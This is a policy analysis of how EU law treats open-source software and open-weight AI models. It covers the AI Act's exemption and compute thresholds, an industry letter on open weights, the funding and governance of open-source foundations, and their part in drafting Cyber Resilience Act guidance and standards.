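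Figures on how far open models lag behind closed ones can't settle whether the exemption helps or harms safety. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes between the lag between releases, the time a particular user would need to find a substitute, and the attacks or protection that occur in practice. If a developer withheld a model, a skilled criminal group might lose only a few weeks, while a beginner might lose a year. Claims that restrictions delay misuse, or that openness favours defenders, therefore depend on who would be delayed and what protection others could put in place meanwhile.

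Biology may favour attackers more than software does, because nobody can send out a vaccine as quickly as a software update. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risks. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The best models in the test, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The results show that an open model can be close to the frontier in a dangerous field, although a test of knowledge does not show that someone could carry out an attack.

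### What developers publish about safety

Safety practices vary considerably among developers of open-weight models. OpenAI's biology test was part of a check on what people might do with gpt-oss after tampering with it, which is the right thing to check for a model that nobody can withdraw once it is released. EleutherAI has published everything needed to train its language models, including a documented 800-gigabyte dataset. Papadatos's criticism appeared in an article whose main conclusion was that open-weight models had caught up on capability but not on safety.

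Governments have done some of the testing. In August 2026 The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk covered certain closed models but apparently no open ones. In the EU, the exemption removes developers' duty to keep records of testing and evaluation. Many careful developers will publish these records anyway, so the public loses most from the exemption when developers test little or keep their results private.

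### Open-washing

Open-washing means using the open-source label for a model while withholding its training data or restricting what people may do with it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes that developers often present a release as open when they share only the weights. In 2024, Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse graded more than 45 text and image systems on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, documentation, licence and means of access. They found that many supposedly open-source models were "open weight" at best, and warned against judging openness by a single feature such as the licence.

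Kimi K3 is a recent example of partial openness. Moonshot published the model's weights, code and training infrastructure and explained how it collected the data, but kept the datasets private. As Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes, outsiders therefore cannot reproduce the model from scratch. Moonshot shared much more than some developers do, and "open-weight" is an accurate label, but "open source" would suggest that outsiders could study how the data shaped the model.

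A company can't obtain the AI Act's exemption just by calling its model open source. The Commission's guidelines exclude models whose licences limit commercial use or the number of users, which addresses one kind of open-washing. But the guidelines don't cover withheld training data, and although the Act still requires a summary of that data, a summary doesn't let people search the data itself, as the reporter did in the Lensa case.

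The legislators' view that an open model is already highly transparent is plausible for EleutherAI's models. It is much less plausible for a model released with little more than weights and a short description, because the waived documentation covers training and testing, the subjects on which such a release gives the least information. The Act could instead waive the documentation only for developers who also publish their data and training code. Some could not do this because of copyright or privacy, but they could write the documentation, as closed-model providers do.

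### The companies' letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft (Fortune, 2026) published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter to American policymakers. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had come out eight days earlier, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. None of the 25 original signatories sold access to its own closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI signed later, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

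The companies acknowledged that publishing weights carries "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that prohibition was the wrong response because defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. They added that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Several of the letter's arguments resemble those that open-source groups made to the European Parliament in 2023, although the letter does not mention the AI Act.

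| | Open-source groups, 2023 | Companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What they mean by open | Weights, training data and code | Weights that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run |
| Why openness is safer | Outsiders can audit models and find risks | The same, and defenders need comparable models |
| What rules they accept | Duties in proportion to risk, with oversight and liability for harm | Protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" |
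| Whose independence they want | Europe's, from foreign and proprietary firms | American leadership, and customers' freedom from a single supplier |
| What governments should fund | Public supercomputers for research and supervised tests of the riskiest systems | Computing for startups and researchers, shared datasets and evaluation tools |

Supporters of open-source AI compared it with open-source software in both years. In September 2023, LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* called open source the "gold standard" for AI security and compared it to Linux. The companies also wrote that open-source software had shown that transparency is more secure than secrecy. This argument is weaker for model weights, because people can examine them but can't read them like code, and the developer can't correct faults in copies already in use.

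EleutherAI and its partners differed most from the companies over regulation. In 2023 they called for standards, oversight and clear liability, and accepted risk assessments for all foundation models on the market. The companies proposed no duty to test a model before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm may be sensible for products that can be recalled, but it is a poor rule for open models, which can't be recalled once released.

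EleutherAI, GitHub and Hugging Face signed both the July 2023 paper and the 2026 letter. LAION, Creative Commons and Open Future signed only the paper. The letter leaves out what EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote about regulation in 2023, though they may well still believe it.

Commercial interests were also involved. The State of AI pointed out that Nvidia would probably sell more chips if thousands of companies ran their own models. Anthropic makes its money from closed models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent company not to sign. In Anthropic's reply, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a ban on open-weight models but wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He doubted that wide access would help defenders more than attackers, particularly in biology.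 The law firm Mishcon de Reya objected that Anthropic's concern about China was about which state held powerful AI, not about safety. That criticism does not affect the testing proposal, which resembles the AI Act in basing the heaviest duties on capability rather than on the licence.

### Does the compute limit catch the right models?

The AI Act would answer most of the safety objections if its systemic-risk rules covered every open model with dangerous abilities. But developers now achieve much more with training runs below the 10^25 threshold. Estimates from Epoch AI show how far this has gone:

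| Model | Weights | Released | Estimated training operations | Epoch's capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |

The threshold covers the oldest and weakest model in the table but none of the three open models. One of those three, gpt-oss-120b, nearly matched OpenAI's best closed model on biological knowledge. The figures are estimates, and the one for GPT-5 is speculative, but the open models are so far below the threshold that small errors would not put them above it. Kimi K3 is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and may exceed the threshold.

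The Act's threshold also counts only training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that this leaves out the computation a model uses while answering, although more of it can improve the result. It cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified other ways to reach frontier abilities below the threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing models.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, sets out the advantages of using training compute as a measure. Developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it mostly singles out well-funded organisations. Erben and colleagues found that the link between training compute and capability had weakened, but still considered compute the best measure available before deployment. They recommended using regularly updated thresholds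 to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

This would work for a law about frontier models, but it works badly for open ones. If closed models fill most of the top places, an open model that trails by six months may never be on the list, however much damage it could do. The legal definition has the same weakness, because it describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models'. An open model could therefore stop meeting the definition when a competitor releases a better closed model, even though the open model is no safer than before.

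Lowering the threshold would help for a while. A limit of 3 × 10^24 operations would cover all three open models in the table, and would be more than 20 times the computation used to train the volunteers' 7-billion-parameter model described earlier. But it would also place heavy duties on some models that pose no unusual danger, and would need lowering again as training became more efficient.

The Commission can instead designate individual models below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for designating ESM3, a biology model trained with about 10^24 operations. The Commission has said that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents. Designation is the better answer to efficient training because it is based on what a model can do, but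 somebody has to examine the model first.

For open weights, that examination has to come before release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now restrict access to a model, but a restriction does not delete copies that people have already downloaded. Developers have to notify the Commission in advance only if they expect to cross the compute threshold, so it may first hear of a model below the threshold on the day it appears. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 online on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which left some time to act. AISI and CAISI released their first results on 23 July. The AI Act does not require developers to leave such an interval.

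## Did the open-source organisations speak for volunteers or for companies?

Technology companies fund much of the work of the organisations that campaigned on the two laws. The organisations still sided with volunteers on the main question in the Cyber Resilience Act, which was who must certify a product. They did not ask legislators to make companies pay for maintenance, but neither did the volunteers who voted at Debian. Their record on AI is more mixed, because three organisations that accepted duties for large models in 2023 signed a companies' letter in 2026 that proposed no testing before release.

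### Who funds and governs the organisations

The main organisations differ a good deal in legal form and in who has the final say. One of them, Free Software Foundation Europe, campaigns for people's freedom to use, study and change the software they depend on.

| Organisation | Legal form | Main funders or owner | Who governs | Who set its positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation | US business league | Member companies, project services, events | A board on which most directors represent companies | Staff, with a board policy committee since 2025 |
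| Eclipse Foundation | Belgian non-profit | Member organisations, mostly companies | A board with seats for the largest members and some elected seats | Staff |
| Apache Software Foundation | US charity | Corporate sponsors and donors | Individual members elect the board | A public affairs officer |
| Python Software Foundation | US charity | Sponsors, grants and donors | Members elect the board | Staff and board |
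| OpenForum Europe | Belgian non-profit | EU grants and other funders | An association of individuals | Staff, with partner organisations |
| Open Source Initiative | US charity | Corporate sponsors and donors | A board, with member votes on some seats in 2023 | Staff |
| Free Software Foundation Europe | German association | Donors and grants | Members elect the leadership | Staff |
| Debian | None of its own | Donors, through partner non-profits | Developers, who elect a leader | A vote of all developers |
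| NLnet Labs | Dutch foundation | Support contracts, grants and donors | A board | Staff |
| GitHub | US company | Microsoft | Microsoft | Policy staff |
| Hugging Face | US company | Customers and investors, including Google, Amazon and Nvidia | Founders and investors | Staff from several teams |
| EleutherAI | US non-profit | Donors and grants, including from Hugging Face | A board | Staff, with partner organisations |
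| LAION | German association | Donors and research grants | Members elect the board | Its leaders, with partner organisations |

The Linux Foundation is the most closely tied to industry. Siviq's *The Linux Foundation*, which draws on the foundation's tax filing, lists it under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code. That section is for business leagues, which promote their members' common interests, while a charity has to serve a public purpose. The Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* names 23 directors and lists 18 of them with a company, such as Google, Meta, Microsoft, Huawei or OpenAI. The foundation expected revenue of $311 million that year, 43% from membership fees and donations. It planned to spend $8.4 million, about 3% of its costs, on the Linux kernel project, although companies also employ many kernel developers directly.

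The foundation's chair, Nithya Ruff, wrote in the same report that solo developers make important contributions but "it's the enterprises that carry the most water". Going by LWN's count of who wrote the changes, this is true of the kernel. The foundation also informs its member companies' lawyers and policy teams about open source. It is open about its ties to companies, but a legislator would be wrong to treat it as the voice of volunteers.

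Eclipse is more European and less purely commercial. In *A message from the Executive Director*, Milinkovich reports 304 member organisations, 96 staff and revenue of 15.4 million euros for 2025. Eclipse expects nearly two thirds of its 2026 revenue to come from membership and working-group fees. Of its 15 "strategic" members, 11 are companies, including Microsoft, SAP and Huawei. The others are research or public bodies, such as the European Space Agency.

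A strategic member's seat on the Eclipse board belongs to the organisation. When Microsoft's director resigned in December 2025, the board appointed a replacement "on behalf of Microsoft Corp" (Eclipse Foundation, 2025). Committers, the developers with the right to change a project's code, elect only three directors, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *2026 election process*. Smaller member organisations elect another three. Committers who work for member companies can also vote and stand, so the committers' seats don't necessarily go to volunteers.

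Sponsoring the Apache or Python foundation does not buy a seat on its board. Sponsors can still withdraw their money, though, and a foundation with salaries to pay will take that into account. Debian is less exposed to this pressure because most of its work does not depend on staff it pays itself.

OpenForum Europe's funding is harder to trace. LobbyFacts' *OpenForum Europe AISBL*, which republishes data from the EU's Transparency Register of lobbyists, gives a total budget of 370,573 euros for 2021. Two Commission grants made up 18% of that, and the entry does not name the sources of the rest. The think tank declared the equivalent of 9.75 full-time lobbyists and no commercial interests. Its last listed meeting with a commissioner, a commissioner's staff or a director-general was in February 2019. The register does not cover meetings with more junior officials, so the think tank may still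 have met them during the campaigns.

Microsoft, by comparison, declared an EU lobbying budget of 7 million euros, according to Euronews (2025). The digital industry as a whole spent 113 million euros in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025), which cites two groups that monitor lobbying. Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists* warns against comparing such figures directly, because commercial bodies report only what they spend on lobbying, while non-commercial ones report their entire budget. OpenForum Europe's figure therefore overstates its lobbying spending, and the real gap between it and Microsoft is wider. However, Microsoft's lobbying budget also covers subjects unrelated to open source.

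### How the organisations set their positions

Only Debian put its position to a general vote. Any Debian developer could propose a text if five others supported putting it on the ballot. The discussion ran for three weeks from 12 November 2023, partly on public mailing lists, and produced the three rival texts described earlier. Developers then ranked them, along with "none of the above". Debian compares the options in pairs and chooses the one that beats all the others. A text also needs at least 48 voters who prefer it to "none of the above".

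All three texts easily met that condition, so most voters would have preferred any of them to making no statement. Only 163 people voted, or 16% of the developers entitled to do so, according to the ballot statistics in Debian's *Statement about the EU Legislation 'Cyber Resilience Act and Product Liability Directive'*. Some of them probably write open-source software for a living. According to the winning text, Debian does not track people's employment, so nobody can tell how the volunteers among them voted.

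Debian's procedure took 45 days from the start of the discussion to publication. The developer who proposed the vote wrote in Debian's *Call for vote* (2023) that legislators would probably adopt the law before the vote ended, but thought it important to take a public stand anyway. That is a reasonable aim for a statement of principle, but the procedure is too slow for responding to a compromise text that may change overnight.

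An organisation's staff can respond in time to influence a law's wording. Techzine's *'Regulations are no fun, but uncertainty is even less so'* describes Mirko Boehm of Linux Foundation Europe as a bit proud of having influenced one formulation in the Cyber Resilience Act. One person who knows the subject and the negotiators can do this in an afternoon, but nobody outside the organisation gets to approve the wording first, and the members may never hear of it.

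Hugging Face says its AI policy work draws on its researchers, engineers and lawyers, and on the needs of the people who use its website. This is probably better than leaving policy to a communications department. But the company's staff still decide which of those needs to raise with politicians, and users have no vote on the decision.

Elected boards are a compromise between the two methods, since members can replace directors whose policies they dislike. But these elections give directors only a weak mandate on EU policy, because a Python Software Foundation member choosing a director is probably thinking more about conferences, grants and packaging.

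Since the Act passed, much of the open-source side has worked through Eclipse's working group on regulatory compliance. *The Eclipse Foundation Launches the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group* (Harris, 2024) lists Apache, Python, the Open Source Initiative, NLnet Labs and OpenForum Europe as taking part from the start, along with Bosch, Siemens and Nokia, but not Debian. When GitHub joined in August 2025, its head of developer policy, Mike Linksvayer, praised the group for getting a diverse community to "speak with one voice in Brussels" (Harris, 2025, *Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group Welcomes New Members and Provides First Resources*). Microsoft and Red Hat joined in the same round as strategic members. Officials find a single voice easier to deal with, but it can hide a split as close as the one within Debian.

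### What developers knew about the law

The Linux Foundation surveyed 685 people from the open-source world around January 2025, a few weeks after the Cyber Resilience Act entered into force. It asked how familiar they were with the Act, then asked those with some knowledge about its deadlines and whom it covers. Manufacturers, stewards and non-commercial developers each got separate questions about their own situation. *Unaware and Uncertain* (Hermansen, 2025) summarises the results. The foundation repeated the survey a year later with 843 people, and *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026) compares the two surveys.

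| Finding | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not familiar, or only slightly familiar, with the Act | 62% | 66% |
| Knew that it applies in full from 2027 (of those with some knowledge) | About 25% | 34% |
| Non-commercial developers unsure whether it affects them | Over 50% | 61% |
| Manufacturers that wait for open-source projects to fix flaws | 46% | 51% |
| Stewards with a security policy | 74% | 61% |

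The small changes between the years mean little. The second survey reached more people in North America, where fewer knew about the Act, and the figures for stewards come from only 34 and 28 respondents.

Of 109 non-commercial developers surveyed in 2026, 61% were unsure whether the Act applied to their contributions and 13% thought it did. At most 26% therefore knew about the protection that campaigners had spent a year winning for them. The foundation found its respondents through its own subscribers, partner communities and social media, so the average maintainer probably knows even less.

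The foundation had trouble reaching its own audience too. Of 396 survey respondents who already knew something about the Act, 48% had not heard of any initiatives on it by the foundation or its security project, OpenSSF. In France, the business association CNLL and the consultancy inno³ got only 70 responses to a similar survey, and half of those were incomplete, according to inno³'s *CRA and Open Source*.

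Most maintainers therefore can't have told their spokespeople what to ask for, or checked afterwards what they got. That doesn't show that maintainers disagreed with them, because people can be well represented on a law they have never read. In the 2026 survey, 59% of the non-commercial developers said that clear guidance on their status would reassure them about continuing to contribute. The campaigners had also wanted legal clarity most, so they seem to have judged the volunteers' needs correctly.

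The Linux Foundation has an interest in these results because it offers a course on the Act, and Lawson recommends more funding for foundations that support stewards. That is a reason to be careful with the recommendations, although the figures do not make the foundation look good.

### A test for capture

Company funding creates a risk of capture but does not prove it, and neither do requests that would have helped everyone, such as a clearer definition of commercial activity. Cases where volunteers and large companies wanted different things are more informative. If the organisations sided with the companies in those cases, and the public was worse off as a result, that would be good evidence of capture.

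Volunteers' and manufacturers' interests conflicted over who should be responsible for certifying products, since manufacturers would have saved work if volunteers had done it. The organisations sided with the volunteers against the apparent interest of some of their funders, and the public probably gained as well.

A blanket exemption for open-source software would have been worth most to large companies that sell open-source products, since many volunteers could have managed with a narrower one. The January 2023 submission included it as an option, but the Open Source Initiative's staff had turned against it by September. Debian's voters came to the same view, preferring two other texts to one that asked the EU not to distinguish between commercial and non-commercial use.

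### Who pays for maintenance

A law that made companies pay for the components they use would benefit volunteers at the companies' expense. Aertsen raised the problem in 2022, but neither the January submission to the Commission nor the open letter of April 2023 asked for compulsory contributions, and the final law does not require them.

The lack of a proposal for a compulsory levy looks like the strongest evidence that company money shaped the campaign, since an organisation that depends on voluntary fees has an obvious reason not to propose one. However, none of Debian's three texts asked for a levy either, and no sponsor could veto those. Other possible explanations include a dislike of making free software conditional on payment, and the difficulty of asking for relief and money in the same letter. A levy would also have needed a rule for dividing the money among many thousands of projects,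 and nobody had one ready.

The Linux Foundation has since tried to persuade companies that paying is in their own interest. Lawson estimates that an average organisation maintains 86 private, modified copies of open-source components. At 60 hours of work per copy and $50 an hour, this costs about $258,000 per release cycle. Contributing the changes to the original projects would let all their users share the work. For organisations with fewer than 250 employees, the estimate falls to about $7,000.

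The argument is sensible but hasn't convinced everyone. In the same report, 20% of manufacturers had already decided not to contribute security fixes in future, and 39% did not know whether they would. Half of the stewards named financial support as one of their main needs. Unmaintained code is a risk to whoever uses it, so the public is affected too. The organisations' silence on compulsory payment therefore did some harm, though legislators probably would not have agreed to a levy.

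### Companies as stewards

The steward category raises a different conflict, because its light duties and exemption from fines would appeal to any company. A company can't claim the lighter rules for a program it sells, but it may qualify for them with a free project that it controls and earns no money from.

A self-employed developer who sells a small open-source program has a manufacturer's duties. The April letter did not ask for the small-business exemption that Debian later asked for in the statement Norwood published. The January submission would have helped people who sell support for free software, but not those who sell the software itself. The Open Source Initiative took up the problem mainly after the deal, when it was too late to change the text.

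Large companies had little to gain from full duties for one-person businesses, so industry capture does not explain this outcome well. The foundations' staff more likely concentrated on the problem they knew best, the legal position of foundations. Legislators might well have refused to lighten the duties on one-person businesses anyway, given how many software businesses are small. Even so, the organisations gained a legal category made for them, while individuals who depend on selling their work did not.

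### Limits on large AI models

The AI Act's systemic-risk duties are an expense for companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations. The duties cost volunteers nothing directly, because almost no volunteer group can afford to train such a model. Volunteers could lose indirectly if companies published fewer large models for them to build on.

GitHub was among the six organisations that proposed two tiers of duties in July 2023. The heavier tier would have applied to OpenAI, whose main investor at the time was GitHub's owner, Microsoft. This is fairly good evidence that GitHub's policy staff had some independence from Microsoft, although Microsoft may have expected rules for large models anyway and preferred predictable ones.

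The situation had changed by July 2026, when EleutherAI, GitHub and Hugging Face signed the letter on open weights that Nvidia and Microsoft led. GitHub could hardly have opposed Microsoft, its owner, in public. Hugging Face's business depends on people downloading models from its website, and Nvidia is one of its investors. EleutherAI has received money from Hugging Face.

The organisations may have had reasons other than money for signing the letter. A volunteer who uses Chinese models would have wanted to stop an American ban on them as much as any company did. A signatory may have supported the main point and overlooked what the letter left out. But testing before release matters most for the public's safety, and leaving it out was in the companies' interest. The organisations could have signed the letter and published their earlier conditions alongside it.

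The Linux Foundation also works on the AI Act, and reports that it helped Hugging Face, Mozilla and others develop guidance on applying the law, so that open-source methods remain a workable way to develop AI responsibly. Volunteers and companies can both support that aim. If the foundation ever has to take a position on stricter duties for the largest open models, directors from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI will take part in the discussion, and the foundation has no comparable group of members with a stake in strict rules.

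### What company money paid for

The best reply to all this is that companies paid for work that also benefited volunteers. Alpha-Omega, which pays for Python's security developer, began with money from Microsoft and Google. Member companies' fees help pay Eclipse's policy staff in Brussels. The volunteers who work on the compression library paid for none of this, and the final law protects them whether or not they belong to a foundation. Without company money, fewer people would have been available to explain to 27 governments why accepting donations for software is different from selling it.

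The reply is convincing for the Cyber Resilience Act because the companies needed the volunteers to keep publishing. It does not apply to questions where their interests differ. It also does not show what the organisations would have asked for with other funders. They did not ask for compulsory payment, which is the omission that matters most to volunteers.

Eclipse has found one way to get large users to pay without a law requiring it. It runs a registry of add-ons for programming tools, which handles more than 300 million downloads a month. Since April 2026 it has offered companies a managed version with guaranteed service, and Milinkovich names Amazon Web Services, Google and the AI coding company Cursor as its first customers. The public registry is still free for everyone else. This works because the companies would notice within minutes if the registry went down. The developers of a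 small library inside a router have no such service to sell, and the library's users may not know it is there.

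## Which ways of taking part have worked since the Cyber Resilience Act was adopted?

Open-source organisations have had the most success with the Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which on most disputed points favours people who give software away. Their work on technical standards has taken far more effort and has achieved less so far. As in the original campaign, they have been better at limiting developers' duties than at winning measures that would make software more secure, such as a deadline for companies to share their fixes.

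### Three seats in the expert group

The Commission invited applications for its expert group on the Act in October 2024 and named the members on 11 December. The group helps to prepare delegated acts and advises on how to apply the law, according to *The composition of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) Expert Group* (Rico, 2024). Juan Rico works for the Eclipse Foundation, which won one of the four seats for non-governmental organisations. The Apache Software Foundation and OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's security project, each won one too. The fourth went to ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting.

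This was a big change from 2022, when the Commission's list of groups to consult did not mention open-source foundations. But even with three seats out of four, open-source organisations were a small part of the group. OpenSSF's *CRA Expert Group Composition* (2024) reports that companies and business associations were the largest groups outside government. The attendance list in the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026) includes 23 organisations from outside government, 19 of them companies or business associations, such as Cisco, Microsoft, Siemens and DIGITALEUROPE. Authorities from 26 member states and four independent experts also attended.

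Only ANEC, a consumer body, represents the people who use digital products. The foundations care about security and know a lot about it, but they took part to explain how the Act affects those who write software. If developers and users wanted different things, ANEC would have to argue against nearly everyone else taking part.

Applying was free, but membership takes staff time. The group had met five times by June 2026, and its members could also attend four workshops that spring, one on open source. They could join remotely, which helps organisations without a Brussels office. Only members may attend, so an ordinary maintainer has to rely on a foundation to pass on questions and report back.

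After the public consultation on the guidance, the Commission sent the group's members revised sections as it finished them, so they could comment on wording that outsiders saw only in the published text. The minutes don't record who raised which point, so it is impossible to credit a particular change to a particular foundation. Companies in the group had the same access, and industry was also pleased with the result. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* welcomed revisions on scope, routine security fixes and product support that addressed several of the coalition's concerns.

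### How the standards bodies choose drafters

The Commission asked the three European standards organisations for around 41 standards under the Act. Fifteen are "horizontal" standards, which set general rules for all kinds of products. The rest are "vertical" standards for particular products, such as browsers or routers. In its draft request, the Commission told the organisations to ensure that the open-source community could take part effectively, and to provide evidence that they had done so.

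In *Tracking CRA implementation for Free and Open Source Software and its Stewards*, Aertsen called this promising but expected it to be difficult, because standards bodies are organised by country, charge people to take part, or do both. The Open Source Initiative's *CRA standards request draft published* warned that if the community did not take up the offer, corporations claiming to speak for the community would.

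| | CEN and CENELEC | ETSI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends drafters | National standards bodies, plus some partner organisations | More than 900 member organisations, which join directly |
| How a maintainer gets in | The standards body in the maintainer's country has to nominate them | A member organisation registers them as its delegate |
| Main work under the Act | The horizontal standards and some vertical ones | 18 vertical standards |
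| Early drafts | Access is limited | Anyone could read them and comment online |

National delegations suit an industry whose firms each have a home country. But an open-source project may have maintainers in a dozen countries, several outside Europe, and no national body has a particular reason to nominate any of them. In their slides at FOSDEM in February 2026, CEN and CENELEC said the standards system had long been "largely unknown to open source communities", and listed limited access, barriers to participation and a cultural gap among the current problems.

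Partner organisations can also send people to CEN and CENELEC under a liaison agreement. It isn't clear when Eclipse obtained one. In *Formation of the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group*, van Gulik (2024) wrote that the group Eclipse hosts had already secured formal liaison status, but StandICT.eu (2026) reported that Eclipse had applied for it. Whatever its liaison status at the time, the Eclipse Foundation (2025) said in August 2025 that it had sent detailed comments on the main horizontal draft, mostly to stop the wording from accidentally excluding open-source ways of working.

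ETSI is easier for a developer to join because the Linux Foundation, Eclipse, the Open Source Initiative and Mozilla are all members. *Contributing to CRA Standardization* (2025), a set of slides from the free-software conference SFSCON, advised developers to ask one of these foundations to name them as a delegate. A developer needs only the foundation's agreement and a lot of time, since the ETSI group that drafts the standards meets every week.

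### ETSI's public drafts

ETSI also let people comment without joining. It put its drafts on GitLab, a website for collaborating on code, and handled the comments in monthly batches from September 2025 until the end of March 2026. Standards bodies normally show their work to the public much later. The Open Source Initiative had pushed for open consultations, and its *Help us improve the EU Cyber Resilience Act Standards!* claimed some of the credit for this one. It invited developers to comment on ten product areas, including operating systems, password managers and VPNs.

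The same SFSCON slides contain a sample from the draft on network interfaces, the hardware and software that connect a device to a network. The draft rates a product from 0 to 3 according to how public the attached network is. If the rating is above 0, the manufacturer must use an analysis tool to check the source code of all the product's software for memory errors, a common cause of vulnerabilities.

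A company that built the two volunteers' compression library into a network card would therefore have to scan their code too. It might well send them every warning the tool produced, including false ones. A clause in a standard could thus create work for the volunteers even though they have no duties under the Act. The Open Source Initiative wanted developers to look for effects like this.

The rules for commenting were strict. ETSI's *How to comment on the draft standards?* (2026) required each comment to identify a section, propose exact wording and give a reason. ETSI would note a comment without concrete wording but not act on it. ETSI also told commenters not to use AI language models to write their comments. The drafting group decided on each comment by consensus and promised to publish its decisions. These rules are reasonable for people who have to work through hundreds of pages,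 but they favour commenters who already know how to write a standard.

Jordan Maris, the Open Source Initiative's EU policy analyst, told developers that they also couldn't reply to issues other people had raised, or submit edits directly as they would in a software project. But Maris said that many of the rapporteurs, who lead the drafting of individual standards, came from the open-source community and could adopt wording suggested in a comment. Having open-source people in those roles may have mattered more than the comments.

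No one seems to have published how many comments came from open-source projects, or how many of those ETSI accepted. The consultation was clearly more open than the usual procedure, but nobody can yet say how much it changed the standards. It also covered only ETSI's vertical standards. Most products will rely on the horizontal standards, and CEN and CENELEC held no comparable consultation on those.

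From 16 April 2026, ETSI warned commenters that it might only consider new comments in a later revision. To influence the first version, they also had to go through their national standards body. In August, ETSI opened the formal enquiry on 17 vertical drafts. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 13 August 2026, ETSI Opened the Public Enquiry* (2026), comments could come from 41 organisations across Europe, including the national bodies, and from four "societal partners" that represent consumers, the environment, trade unions and small businesses. Open source has no such partner. Anyone could read the drafts, though the one on boot managers, the programs that start an operating system, has roughly 100 numbered requirements.

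### Which standards exist so far

According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Where the CRA stands today* (2026), two horizontal standards had passed their final vote by November 2026 and were about to be published. EN 40000-1-1 defines the vocabulary, and EN 40000-1-2 covers general principles, risk management and the product's life cycle. Both missed the Commission's deadline of 30 August. A third standard, EN 40000-1-3, is still a draft. It sets out how manufacturers should handle vulnerabilities, so it will matter most to the maintainers who receive manufacturers' reports. Final versions of ETSI's 17 standards were expected by December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act*.

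None of these standards has legal effect yet. A product that follows one is presumed to comply only after the Commission has assessed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. With about a year left before the main duties start, manufacturers are therefore designing their products against drafts. The delay is less serious for companies that sell open-source products, because they can usually assess these themselves. Makers of proprietary "important" products may need an outside assessor if the standards are late.

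In June 2026, the Commission was also preparing a second request, for products outside the listed categories. It promised to consult the expert group on the text, so the three foundations will have a say in what the Commission asks for.

### A proposal to change the standards system

In 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe and expected open-source communities to benefit significantly. The proposal would add requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, and is meant to make standards easier to obtain in digital form. It would also create a Chief Standardisation Officer and a centre of excellence.

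Another part deals with "designated" standards organisations and with requests for common specifications. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, common specifications are technical requirements that the Commission can adopt itself if the standards bodies fail to produce standards. This part could help open source more than any new rule on inclusiveness if it let the Commission turn to organisations where software developers already work, because developers would not have to learn a system built around national delegations.

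OpenForum Europe has campaigned for such changes for many years, so its support is unsurprising. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, so the reform will come too late for the first standards under the Cyber Resilience Act.

### The Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group

In 2024, seven foundations (Apache, Blender, Eclipse, OpenSSL, PHP, Python and Rust) announced that they would write common specifications for secure software development, based on what open-source projects already do. Eclipse hosts the resulting Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group under its usual member-governed system, with added representation for the open-source community, as van Gulik explained in *Open Source Community Unites to Build CRA-Compliant Cybersecurity Processes*.

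Anyone can follow the mailing list and comment on documents for free. To become a formal member, NLnet Labs had to become an associate member of Eclipse before it could join as a foundation. Aertsen thought joining was worth trying, mainly to help work out what stewards should do, but he repeated a warning from his time in Brussels that if open source looks neatly organised to a policymaker, the policymaker is probably talking only to the industry part of it. The group's members include large companies, which is a reason to take that warning seriously.

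The ORC Working Group's most useful product for ordinary developers is probably its *CRA FAQ*. In September 2026 it had 17 entries for maintainers, 17 for stewards and seven for manufacturers. It also reproduced the Commission's 77 answers and listed topics on which the Commission still had to give guidance. Eclipse paid for the website.

The quality was uneven. The ORC Working Group's *Open source projects* (2025) tried to explain which projects the Act covers, but warned that nobody on the responsible task force had reviewed the answer and that it might be wrong. It also left out organisations, pending clarification from the Commission. The group was open about these limits, but a maintainer who wanted a definite answer would have had to wait for the guidance.

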